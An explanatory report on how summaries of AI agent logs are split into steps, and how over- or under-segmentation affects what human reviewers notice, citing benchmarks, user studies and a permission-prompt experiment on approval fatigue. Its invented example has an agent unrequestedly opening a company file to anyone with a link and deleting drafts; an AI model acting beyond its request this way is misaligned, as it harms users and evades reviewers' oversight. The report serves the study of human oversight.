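# Over-segmentation versus under-segmentation in summaries of AI agent activity

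## What are over-segmentation and under-segmentation in a summary of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer, one action at a time. It reads the screen or the output of the last command, clicks or types something, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. The computer records these actions. Few people would read the whole record, so software condenses it into a short list of named steps, which a person reads to approve, follow or check the work.

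Over-segmentation and under-segmentation are opposite mistakes in dividing a summary of an agent's work into steps. A summary over-segments when it splits one piece of work into several steps, for example by using four rows to describe attaching a file to an email. It under-segments when it combines several pieces of work into one step, for example by using a single row for both writing a new document and deleting an old one. The terms come from research on dividing images and text into parts. Hardly any experiments have tested how the way an agent's summary is divided affects what reviewers catch or miss, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related research on permission prompts, code review, and the psychology of how people divide up what they see.

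### What a log contains

An event is one low-level action by the agent, such as a click, a keystroke or a command. The log is the full record of events in order. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop, describes such logs in unusual detail. Each entry holds a screenshot, the model's reasoning, a plain-language description of the action, and the code that moved the mouse or pressed the keys. About three in five actions were clicks of some kind, and about three in ten were keyboard entries. In code, a click is little more than a pair of screen coordinates, so the researchers drew each action onto its screenshot for the people judging it.

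The runs in that collection averaged 55.1 events, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 149. Models differ a good deal. When the same researchers ran 14 models on the benchmark, the average per task went from 31.5 events for a small Qwen model, which completed only a tenth of the tasks, to 201.3 for Minimax M3. Longer assignments produce longer logs. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average to work through one, against about 30 in the benchmark's first version. (A tool call is a single request from the model to do something on the computer, so it corresponds roughly to an event.)

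Only 59.8% of the events in the OSWorld-Pro runs moved any part of the task forward. The rest included misplaced clicks, repeated checks and attempts at things the software did not allow. Claude Opus 5 once went 59 events without progress. A summary has to put these events somewhere, most naturally in the step they were meant to complete.

Events also differ in size from log to log. The software behind the benchmark lets a model bundle several mouse and keyboard actions into one move, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why Kimi K3, an open-weight model, needed only 42.2 events per task. If an agent exports one file and deletes another in a single command, the log has no gap between the two actions, so a summarizer that divides the log between events cannot separate them.

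### From events to steps

A step is a group of events that the reviewer sees as one row with one label. (Benchmark papers often use "step" to mean a single action.) To make steps, software first has to work out what each event did, because a raw click doesn't show its purpose. In the method from *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model that reads images compares the screenshots before and after each event, so that a click at certain coordinates becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". A language model then works backwards through the log, because only later events confirm that a change went through, and groups consecutive events that together produce one meaningful change in a file or other object, such as a revised paragraph. A second pass works forwards and gathers those changes into larger units that each serve one local objective.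 Every unit gets a description. The output therefore has two levels of detail, and the summary's designer must decide which to show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of a computer-use agent, describes finding a level of detail that informs without overwhelming as still a critical challenge.

The reviewer may see the steps before the agent acts, to approve or refuse a proposed action; during the run, as the list grows; or afterwards, to check the finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found them setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its output at the end. The interviews show that these occasions exist, but not how common each is among ordinary users, because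 12 of the 17 worked at one large technology company and programmers are better equipped than most people to read a log.

How best to divide an agent's work depends partly on when the reviewer sees it. Before the agent acts, the reviewer has only a plan or a request, and must accept or refuse as a whole whatever the request groups together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, points out that a person asked to approve a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. During a run, there must be few enough rows for the reviewer to keep up. After the run, the reviewer has more time but less power, since some actions can no longer be undone. The survey describes asking a person only after an irreversible action as notification, not control.

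### An example in three versions

In an invented example, a user tells an agent, "send the Q3 report to the client". The agent does so in 20 events. It finds and opens the report, corrects a figure, exports a PDF, makes the file accessible to anyone with the link, emails the client, and deletes the earlier drafts.

These are six operations. An operation is a set of events that together bring about one change or result that a reviewer could judge separately. A reviewer could be glad that the agent corrected the figure and alarmed that it deleted the drafts, so these are separate operations. Typing the client's address and pressing "send" are parts of one operation. The reference segmentation is a division of the log into operations, usually made by a person, and is the standard for judging automatic summaries. The table compares it with two faulty segmentations. Numbers in brackets refer to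 events.

| What the agent did | Reference (6 steps) | Over-segmented (14 steps) | Under-segmented (2 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the shared drive, types "Q3 report" in the search box, clicks the newest result, opens the file (1–4) | Found and opened the report | Opened the shared drive (1)<br>Searched for the report (2–3)<br>Opened the report (4) | Prepared the report (1–14) |
| Scrolls to the revenue table, clicks a cell, clears it, types the new figure, saves (5–9) | Corrected a figure | Scrolled to the revenue table (5)<br>Changed a figure (6–8)<br>Saved the report (9) | *same step* |
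| Opens the export menu, chooses PDF, confirms (10–12) | Exported a PDF | Opened the export menu (10)<br>Exported a PDF (11–12) | *same step* |
| Opens the sharing settings, selects "anyone with the link" (13–14) | Set sharing to anyone with the link | Opened the sharing settings (13)<br>Set sharing to anyone with the link (14) | *same step* |
| Starts an email, enters the address, writes the message with the link, sends it (15–18) | Emailed the client | Started an email (15)<br>Wrote to the client (16–17)<br>Sent the email (18) | Sent it to the client (15–20) |
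| Selects the earlier drafts, deletes them (19–20) | Deleted earlier drafts | Deleted earlier drafts (19–20) | *same step* |

Two of the six operations deserve more attention than the others because they are consequential actions, meaning actions that are hard to undo, reach outside the working environment, or affect money, access or other people. The sharing change lets anyone with the link open a company document, and the deletion may be hard to reverse. The user asked for neither. The reference segmentation lists them in rows four and six. The 14-step version lists them in rows ten and fourteen, among entries about menus and scrolling. A reviewer who sees only the two labels "Prepared the report" and "Sent it to the client" can't tell that either happened.

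### Counting the errors

A boundary is a point between two neighbouring events where one step ends and the next begins. A log of *n* events has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbours, and a segmentation is a choice of which gaps get a boundary. There are 2 to the power of *n* − 1 possible segmentations, or 524,288 for a log of 20 events.

Researchers who divide text into topics count the same way, using sentences or paragraphs instead of events. Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, distinguishes two ways to get a boundary fully wrong: omitting one that belongs and adding one that does not. Each gap in an agent's log then has one of four outcomes.

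- The summary and the reference both have a boundary there. The boundary is correct.
- Only the summary has one. This is a false boundary, and it cuts an operation in two.
- Only the reference has one. This is a missed boundary, and it joins two operations.
- Neither has one, and the gap is rightly empty.

Over-segmentation means placing false boundaries, and under-segmentation means missing correct ones. In the example, the reference has five boundaries, after events 4, 9, 12, 14 and 18, and none in the other 14 gaps between events. The 14-step version has thirteen boundaries, including all five correct ones and eight false ones. The two-step version has only the boundary after event 14 and misses the other four.

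The number of steps in a summary doesn't reliably show whether it is over- or under-segmented, because false boundaries can offset missed ones. A summary with *c* correct and *f* false boundaries has *c* + *f* + 1 steps. Suppose a summarizer splits the correction of the figure into three steps, joins the export to the sharing change, and joins the email to the deletion. Its summary has six steps, the same number as the reference, but it has two false boundaries and two missed ones. Each missed boundary puts a consequential action in the same step as a routine one. Over- and under-segmentation are primarily properties of particular places in a log, so one summary can easily have both.

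A summarizer has more chances to over-segment than to under-segment. The tasks in OSWorld-Pro break down into 9.2 subgoals on average. A subgoal is a separately checkable milestone, so it is close to an operation. A run of 55 events has 54 gaps between events. If the agent passes through nine subgoals, the summarizer could miss a boundary at eight of those gaps and add a false one at the other 46. These counts don't show how often summarizers make each error, or how many false boundaries are worth accepting to avoid one missed boundary.

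The scheme assumes that each operation occupies one unbroken stretch of the log, which is often not the case. Jiang and colleagues stress that people switch between unrelated goals in a single session and return to old ones later, and an agent with several things to do may do the same. If the agent in the example had corrected one figure, written half the email, and gone back to correct a second figure, any list of unbroken steps would show the correction in two places. This is a limit of the list format that moving the boundaries can't fix, so it would be unfair to count it against the summarizer. Wang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by keeping only tasks in which earlier subgoals must be finished before later ones can begin.

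### Faults that are easy to confuse with these

Sometimes a summarizer separates two operations but puts the boundary slightly off. In the example, it might place the boundary after event 13 instead of event 12, so that opening the sharing settings counts as part of the PDF export. Strict counting would record this small slip as two errors, a missed boundary and a false one. Fournier treats it as a separate kind of error, a near miss, and gives it partial credit. He illustrates this with an eleven-line excerpt from Coleridge's poem *Kubla Khan* that has two reference boundaries. On his scale, where 1 is a perfect match, leaving one boundary out scores 0.5, while putting it a little too early scores 0.75. This leniency makes sense for poems, but in an agent's log a shift is harmless only if the event that matters stays in the step whose label describes it. If the boundary moved one event further,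 past event 14, the sharing change itself would be counted as part of the export.

A label can be wrong even when every boundary is right. If the row for events 13 and 14 reads "Checked the sharing settings", the reviewer sees a separate step but wrongly believes that the agent only checked the settings. A careful label can also make up for a missed boundary. "Prepared the report and opened it to anyone with the link" would cover events 1 to 14 and disclose the sharing change. But rows are short, so the more operations a step contains, the less likely its label is to have room for all of them.

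An omitted event belongs to no step. If the summarizer had dropped events 19 and 20, the reviewer could open every row and find no trace of the deletion. In the two-step version, those events are still inside "Sent it to the client", and a reviewer who opened that row would see them. This difference matters a lot in an expandable summary, where a reviewer can open each step to see the events or smaller steps inside it, because opening a row reveals events hidden by a missed boundary but not events the summarizer left out.

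### Why no single division is right

People do not behave as though there is only one correct way to divide up an activity, although this report has so far treated the reference as the correct answer. In 1973, the psychologist Darren Newtson published a simple method for studying this, in which participants watch a film of someone doing something and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. They press often when asked for the smallest units that seem natural and seldom when asked for the largest, and they are comfortable doing either. (Psychologists call these units "events", a term this report avoids because readers could confuse it with clicks.) In a 2001 review, Jeffrey Zacks and Barbara Tversky argued that people perceive activity as a hierarchy of parts within parts. *The neural basis of event segmentation* describes the behavioural finding that coarse boundaries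 tend to fall where fine boundaries also fall, which suggests that large units contain whole smaller ones.

The grain people choose also depends on their purpose. Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, had 22 people divide a video of manual work at both coarse and fine grains. Some watched a memory chip being fitted in a laptop and others watched a pump being assembled. A separate group of 20 used the same videos to write instructions with as many steps as they liked. They chose a number of steps between the viewers' coarse and fine counts, and their steps corresponded to boundaries the viewers had marked. The participants were students watching manual work, which is a different activity from reading labels on a screen, so the particular grain they chose does not transfer to agents' logs. The more general finding, that people choose a grain to suit their task, plausibly does.

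The three versions in the table nest in this way. Every boundary in the two-step version is also in the six-step one, and every boundary in the six-step version is also in the 14-step one. Any of them could therefore serve as the reference, and the choice would change how the others are judged. The six-step summary misses eight boundaries if the 14-step version is the reference, and has four false ones if the two-step version is. A summary is over-segmented or under-segmented when it is too fine or too coarse for a certain reader with a certain purpose, so the claim is incomplete unless it names both. An engineer trying to find out why an agent opened the wrong file would want the search and the click on separate rows, so the 14-step version is close to ideal. The six-step reference suits a reviewer who wants to know what the agent changed and whether each change was acceptable.

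People can still agree very closely on segments once they have settled how fine the segments should be, so segmentation isn't a matter of taste. In the OSWorld-Pro data, pairs of annotators independently marked which subgoal each event served, and their agreement reached 0.987 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The setup accounts for part of that figure, because annotators were given the list of subgoals and could choose only the current one or the next. According to Fournier, people who divide text without such a list tend to agree on roughly where the segments lie but differ on exactly where the boundaries go. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that much of the disagreement between segmenters is about how finely to divide.

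Some groupings are also wrong at every sensible level of detail. A reader who wanted only a broad outline of the example could accept the sharing change as part of preparing the report, because the client needs a working link. But deleting the old drafts does not help send the report, so even this reader could not accept it as part of the sending step. A fair coarse summary would have three steps: preparing the report, sending it and deleting the old drafts. Even compared with this summary, the two-step version misses the boundary between sending and deleting.

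## Which error do automatic summarizers make more often?

Language models that group an agent's events into steps seem to merge operations more often than they split them. In one hand-checked sample of errors, merges outnumbered splits two to one. Simpler software that cuts a log wherever the screen changes tends to split more often than it merges. The model's instructions, the kind of log and the choice of reference can each reverse these tendencies.

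### Cutting at visible changes

The simplest way to divide a log is to look for a signal that usually accompanies a change of activity. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used such a signal in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* to compare how 48 people and four AI agents carried out 16 work tasks. Their tool averages the squared pixel differences between each screenshot and the next, and places a boundary where the average is large, such as when a code editor replaces a web browser.

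The screen's appearance is a poor guide to the purpose of the work. The researchers found that the pixel rule alone split the logs too finely. For example, zooming in on a page redraws much of the screen without starting anything new. The rule can also miss a boundary. Choosing "anyone with the link" from a small menu changes few pixels, so in the Q3 report example the rule would probably merge the sharing change with the actions before and after it.

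The tool repairs the excess splits by showing neighbouring segments to a language model that can read images and joining those that belong together. For example, it combines adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders into one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". It then summarizes groups of small steps into larger ones until a single goal covers the whole log. According to the paper, the model joins segments with consistent states, tools and goals, but the printed prompt only has it check whether two screens show the same software in front. If that is the whole test, the tool will join unrelated operations in one program and leave an operation that spans two programs split.

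Which error is more common depends on the log. If a person switches back and forth between a spreadsheet and a document ten times to copy figures, a summarizer could record about twenty steps for one operation. If an agent exports, shares and deletes files from a single terminal window, the summarizer could record all of it as one step. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for essentially every task, even visual design, where people worked through menus and windows. A tool that over-segments people's work may therefore under-segment an agent's.

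Pauses have a similar weakness as a signal. A person may well pause between operations, but an agent also pauses whenever a page loads or its model takes longer to decide. Placing a boundary at every long pause would therefore split operations.

Software often cuts a long log to fit the amount of text a language model can read at once, so some boundaries don't correspond to anything in the log. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which is about finding the original cause of an agent's failure, describes a method that starts a new segment when the next event would take the current one past 32,000 characters, and allows at most 80 new events in each. The method later groups neighbouring segments that serve the same subgoal, which can remove a false boundary. But it does not divide segments again, so two operations placed in the same segment stay together.

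Cutting by length can also separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that this leads to faulty evaluations of agents' work, and proposes cutting at a safe point if there is one before the length limit. For example, if one segment ended with a command to delete a folder and the next began with the message "permission denied", a summarizer that read only the first segment could report a deletion that never happened.

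### Asking a language model for a short account

A language model can group events by their purpose, which a comparison of screenshots can't do. But developers usually want a short result and ask for one in the instructions. *Sharingan* (2024), an early system for turning screen recordings into lists of actions, prompted its model to prefer a short list in which each action accounted for many events.

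*FileGram* (2026), which uses records of people's file activity to personalize AI agents, lets its model place at most four boundaries in a log and merges any segment with fewer than three events into the one before it. The six operations in the Q3 report example need five boundaries, so they would exceed the limit. The sharing change and the deletion take only two events each, so the rules would merge the first into the PDF export and the second into the email. This matters little for *FileGram*, which looks for recurring themes in a person's habits, but a reviewer would no longer see separate rows for the two most important operations.

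Whether models merge events depends on what people ask them to do. In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) gave three stories of about 1,500 words to two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0. The models had to copy each story word for word and start a new line at the beginning of each large unit. Twenty people marked the same stories on paper. LLaMA placed more boundaries than the people did, and GPT-4 did so at the most random of three settings. Because the models had to reproduce the whole text, they had no reason to be brief. The study used stories rather than logs, and both models are out of date, but the result fits the idea that models merge events largely because they are asked for a short answer.

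### A pipeline with several stages

Task Model Induction (TMI), the method from Jiang and colleagues, reads a log backwards and then forwards instead of using a single prompt to get a short account. GPT-5.4 carries out every stage. The backward pass keeps failed attempts together with the change they were meant to achieve. The forward pass produces "activities". An activity begins when the user or agent takes up an objective and ends when they achieve, abandon or replace it.

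The model then assigns each activity to a task. It keeps a short profile of every task it has found, including identifying names such as that of a code repository and the address of the website built from it. If no existing task fits, the model creates a new one. A final pass merges tasks that turn out to be the same.

For each task, the model then builds a tree of goals and a tree of procedures, and reconciles the two. Each entry in a tree is a node.

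The instructions for the forward pass favour merging because they tell the model to keep preparatory actions with the objective they enable. This is sensible for an action like opening a menu. In the Q3 report example, however, the model could also treat the sharing change as preparation for the email, since the client needs a working link, and put both in one activity.

Jiang and colleagues traced the pipeline's failures to the stages that caused them, using 1,535 judgments of individual nodes and a hand-coded sample of 120 failures. Segmentation errors affected about 6% of the nodes in the goal trees, and most of these errors merged two intents into one activity. These merges persist because no later stage divides the log again. A false boundary is easier to repair, since a later stage can place both halves under the same goal. *LongRCA Bench* describes a method with the same imbalance.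 Pipelines that build larger units out of smaller ones can therefore end up with more under-segmentation than over-segmentation, even if their first stage makes both errors equally often.

At the level of whole tasks, TMI's most common error was to split a task. To test this, the researchers cut up recorded sessions of people at work and shuffled together pieces from 2 to 15 tasks. In 6.8% of the task labels they checked by hand, the model had labelled a phase of one task, such as cleaning data before analysing it, as a separate task. In about a third of those cases the person had switched to something personal, so a separate task was arguably right. The 6% and the 6.8% count different things in different recordings, so they don't show which error is more common overall, only that one system can lean towards merging at a fine level and splitting at a coarse one.

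Boundaries were hardest to place where the work went badly. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, found that the log supported the start and end of 79.0% of nodes in clean stretches, but only 59.6% during error correction and 60.2% during exploration. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a definite result marking where repair and exploration end. The recordings were of people, but agents' logs, such as those from the OSWorld-Pro runs, also contain many unproductive stretches. The percentages are GPT-5.5's judgments and don't measure agreement with boundaries that people drew. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was more lenient, passing 82.7% of all nodes on this check where GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%.

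### Counting merges and splits by hand

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on which error is more common. The paper's system, MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), describes a log at four levels, from clicks and keystrokes up to goals. The third level, called methods, comes closest to single operations. A method segment is an unbroken run of events that does one kind of thing to one item in one place, such as adding a video to a presentation. Claude Sonnet 5 chooses the boundaries and labels at this level.

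The researchers annotated 30 logs by hand, with 2,342 actions in total, and compared the system's output with their own. They inspected 136 errors at the level of methods:

| Error | Share of 136 errors |
|---|---|
| Boundary in the wrong place | 38.2% |
| Neighbouring segments merged | 36.8% |
| One segment split | 18.4% |
| Right boundaries, wrong label | 6.6% |

Excluding misplaced boundaries, MAP merged twice as often as it split. The imbalance is larger than it looks, because there are far more places to add a false boundary than to miss a correct one. If MAP's logs had the same proportions as a typical OSWorld-Pro run, with 8 correct boundaries and 46 other gaps, MAP was roughly ten times as likely to miss a given correct boundary as to add a false one at a given gap that should have none.

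MAP's instructions probably explain part of this. They allow a new segment only when the objective, outcome, application or web page changes, and they rule out boundaries for things such as menus, dialogs, retries, checks and pauses. Nearly all of these rules discourage splitting. But the human annotators also worked from written segmentation rules, so different definitions of a segment are unlikely to be the only cause of the model's merges.

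Some of the merges are defensible. In one log, someone opened a browser, closed it, switched to another browser and searched. The annotator divided this into several segments, while MAP grouped it as one search. Some of the misplaced boundaries are also debatable. When a user opens the "Save As" dialog and then changes a file's format, opening the dialog could belong to the work before it or to the conversion after it.

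The reference also depends mostly on one person's judgment. Two researchers independently annotated three of the logs and refined their instructions until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. One of them then annotated the other 27 alone. Only 10 of the 30 logs came from agents, although those 10 contained 55% of the actions.

Longer logs may be harder to divide. MAP and the annotator assigned 93.0% of actions to the same method on five agent logs averaging 62 actions, and 63.4% on five others averaging 196. The two groups came from different tasks and applications, and agreement varied widely from log to log, so length may not be the cause.

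Wrong labels were rare partly because MAP picks each method from a short fixed list. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark in which models infer what a phone user is trying to do, compares a model's description of each intention with a reference description. Its researchers examined 100 logs that a model had divided correctly and found that most of the worst-scoring descriptions were still too general or left out details such as the app or the object involved.

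### Why coarse summaries score well

Different methods produce very different amounts of detail from the same recordings. Jiang and colleagues ran four methods on 38 recorded sessions of people at work, which averaged 68 minutes and about 1,300 events, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the output. The methods were TMI, joint induction, direct generation and an older workflow tool from Wang, Shao and colleagues. Joint induction is a version of TMI that builds the goals and procedures together in a single pass. Direct generation gives the model the list of activities and asks for the finished result at once.

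| Method | Nodes per session | Coherent nodes | Nodes with supported boundaries | Nodes passing all five checks | Fully valid nodes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older workflow tool | 106.7 | 65.7% | 64.3% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| TMI | 19.5 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 59.0% | 11.5 |
| Joint induction | 8.6 | 99.1% | 80.0% | 70.2% | 6.0 |
| Direct generation | 3.8 | 87.0% | 37.0% | 27.4% | 1.1 |

Some nodes are large goals that contain smaller ones, so these counts don't match the number of rows a reviewer would see. Even so, the most detailed output has 28 times as many nodes as the least detailed.

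Joint induction looks almost perfect on coherence, but the score favours coarse output. A node is coherent if everything in it serves one recognizable objective, and the score is the share of nodes that are coherent, regardless of how much of the log each one covers. A one-row summary of the Q3 report example, "Handled the Q3 report", could easily pass, and it would have no other row to overlap with. In the 14-step version, each of the fourteen steps could fail. The one-row summary would leave out the sharing change and the deletion, but these omissions would not lower a score based only on the existing rows.

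Jiang and colleagues observed this in practice. Their full method gave separate nodes to awkward stretches such as repeated repairs and logging in, and those nodes often failed the coherence check. Joint induction included the same stretches in broader nodes, which avoided the failures.

Direct generation has the fewest nodes but by far the worst boundaries, so coarser output is not better on every measure. A long list can also be uninformative. Only 4.9% of the older tool's nodes avoided overlapping with their neighbours or restating them. The last column of the table accounts for the amount of detail by counting the nodes that passed every check, and there TMI produced nearly twice as many valid nodes as joint induction. This count could reward needless splitting, although the checks for overlap and for a suitable level of detail limit that.

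The older tool did much better in its developers' own tests. Wang, Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 whether each step was distinct from its neighbours, and 83.8% of steps in people's sessions and 98.1% in agents' sessions passed. The two evaluations used different prompts and models, so the gap mainly shows how much such scores depend on the test. The developers also asked the judge whether a step's actions fitted its stated goal, and told it to say yes as long as the actions attempted to make progress towards that goal. Steps with broader goals pass this check more easily, so developers who choose between summarizers on such scores will tend to choose the ones that merge steps.

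### The reference can reverse the verdict

The same summarizer can also over-segment against one reference and under-segment against another. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) showed this with software that divides conversations into topics. The software scores every gap between messages and places a boundary wherever the score passes a threshold, provided that boundaries are at least three messages apart. With the same model and threshold, it placed 2.53 times as many boundaries as the reference in one collection of conversations, but only 0.81 and 0.76 times as many in two others. The first collection consists of separate conversations joined end to end, and its reference marks only the joins.

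In the same tests, TextTiling, a classic method for dividing text into topics, over-segmented, placing 2.69 and 1.84 times as many boundaries as the reference in two collections. CSM, which uses a language model to judge whether neighbouring messages belong together, under-segmented, placing 0.56 and 0.58 times as many. But CSM's ratio depended on its threshold. When Coen tuned the threshold separately for each collection, the ratio was 0.64 in one and 3.97 in the other.

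*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) found a similar mismatch in logs from coding agents that declared their own boundaries as they worked. The first author then marked boundaries in 13 of the logs, seeing only the commands, their outputs and a plain description of each command. The author placed 62 marks, while the agents had declared 40 boundaries. Of those 40, 24 had a mark within one event, compared with 11.5 expected from random marking. Whether the author over-segmented or the agents under-segmented depends on whose boundaries are used as the reference. The author had a stake in the result and lacked an engineer's knowledge of the software projects, but many reviewers will lack that knowledge too.

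The choice of reference cannot explain every difference between methods, because no single reference would make both 106.7 nodes and 3.8 nodes about right for the same session. MAP's two-to-one ratio is less certain. An annotator who preferred slightly broader segments would have agreed with many of its merges and objected to more of its boundaries.

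## What do too many steps cost the reviewer?

Over-segmentation takes up reviewers' time and attention and makes it harder for them to see what the agent was trying to do. It doesn't hide anything outright, and in the 14-step version of the Q3 report example, the sharing change and the deletion each have an accurate row. But the reviewer has to find those two rows among twelve others, still be paying attention when they get there, and work out how the two relate to the rest. There is fairly good evidence that attention fades over a long series of approvals. The evidence that extra boundaries make people lose track of the overall activity is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

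### More rows to read

The labels total 24 words in the six-step reference and 53 in the 14-step version, so at 250 words a minute, the longer version adds only about seven seconds of reading per run. Deciding whether each row is acceptable takes longer. If a reviewer spends five seconds per row, the eight extra rows add 40 seconds to a run and more than an hour to a hundred runs.

Some people already face that much agent activity. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the AI company's own workforce, and found that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's figures by department:

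| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. The estimates are based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model produces.

These figures show why people need summaries, but they don't measure how much over-segmentation burdens reviewers, because they count all of the agents' output, not just the summary rows. They do suggest who would struggle most with extra rows. In four hours of reading a week, someone in marketing could get through a third of the raw output, while an engineer could get through less than 1%. Anthropic is also an extreme case, since it makes the agents and has reorganized its work around them.

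When each row is a request for approval, an unnecessary row also holds up the agent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Much of the waiting was probably unrelated to approvals, because an agent also waits while its user is in a meeting or thinking about the next instruction. Fewer prompts would therefore remove only part of the waiting.

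### Weaker attention to later rows

A reviewer who has approved forty harmless rows has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may start approving without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Over-segmentation makes the habit easier to acquire because it lowers the share of rows that describe a consequential action, from one in three in the reference to one in seven in the 14-step version. All the rows also look alike. An engineer in Anthropic's workforce study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. Similarly, "Opened the export menu" and "Deleted earlier drafts" seem equally urgent when they appear in the same type, one above the other.

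Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

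Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the number of prompts caused this fall, step size matters a good deal. In runs as long as those in OSWorld-Pro, a reviewer who approved every event would see more than fifty prompts in the first run, while one who approved every subgoal would not reach the fiftieth until the sixth run.

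But the number of prompts may not be the cause. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had usually also worked longer, and if time tired them, showing fewer prompts over the same period would not have helped. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the vendor timed the swap at random, or how many testers saw it late. Without random timing, the late group could contain more people who click quickly, who would miss more at any point.

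Fatigue within a session also explains only part of the failure. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have been used to approving commands from previous work, and others may have felt that nothing was at stake because the code wasn't theirs. Whatever the reason, removing every needless row from the summary would not have fixed the problem.

The result applies only partly to summaries. A permission prompt interrupts the user and requires an answer, whereas a row in a finished summary does neither. The interruption makes people look at the prompt, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss it. A prompt typically shows the command, which takes some skill to read, while a summary has a label in plain language. More people might notice "Deleted the customer database" than the command that does it. People checking work on their own files may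 also be more careful than paid testers. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many reviewers would notice the deletion in row fourteen. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to summaries, because it depends less on what a prompt looks like, though its size could differ considerably.

Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. A more direct test would be to show the same run to some reviewers in six rows and to others in fourteen, and count how many in each group noticed the deletion.

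### Prompts and plans

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and a perfectly careful reviewer might approve even more. But it is more worrying given the experiment, in which people approved a command they should have refused.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast to mean that users scrutinize plans more often. Since a plan covers many actions at once, it could also mean that people think harder about one large unit than about many small ones.

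But plan size alone could produce most of this difference. Suppose users object to 3% of individual actions, each independently of the others. The chance that they object to at least one action in a 16-action plan is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. They would reject plans at the observed rate without looking at any action more carefully than they do now. Assuming independence is crude, and real plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that the two rejection rates can't be compared as measures of attention.

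Plans also differ from prompts in content. A user can reject a plan because a different approach seems better, and little is lost by rejecting it before the work has started. Prompts arrive in the middle of the work and mostly concern the means of carrying it out. Rejecting a plan therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user noticed a danger. Approving a plan isn't the same as checking the agent's actions either, although Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable stand-in for what it would do.

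Many users respond to permission prompts by turning some or all of them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which in practice is almost the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Users may have had reasons other than fatigue, such as wanting to leave the agent running overnight, but Anthropic reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automated check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass prompts. If a fine-grained list leads people to stop reviewing, they learn less than they would have from a few broad steps.

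### Does supervising agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way developers design agents is partly to blame.

The argument starts with users' workload. Users are trying to finish their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe, and the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than they can take them in. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgments, and people do not easily switch to slow thought in the middle of a task when a decision needs it.

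Over months, people who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Only the first half of this argument counts clearly against over-segmentation, since extra rows mean more routine decisions and therefore more automatic ones. Reviewers lose skill because they aren't doing the work themselves, and one who reads six well-chosen rows per run loses practice just as surely as one who reads fourteen. Very coarse summaries might even speed up the loss, because they show less of how the agent did the job.

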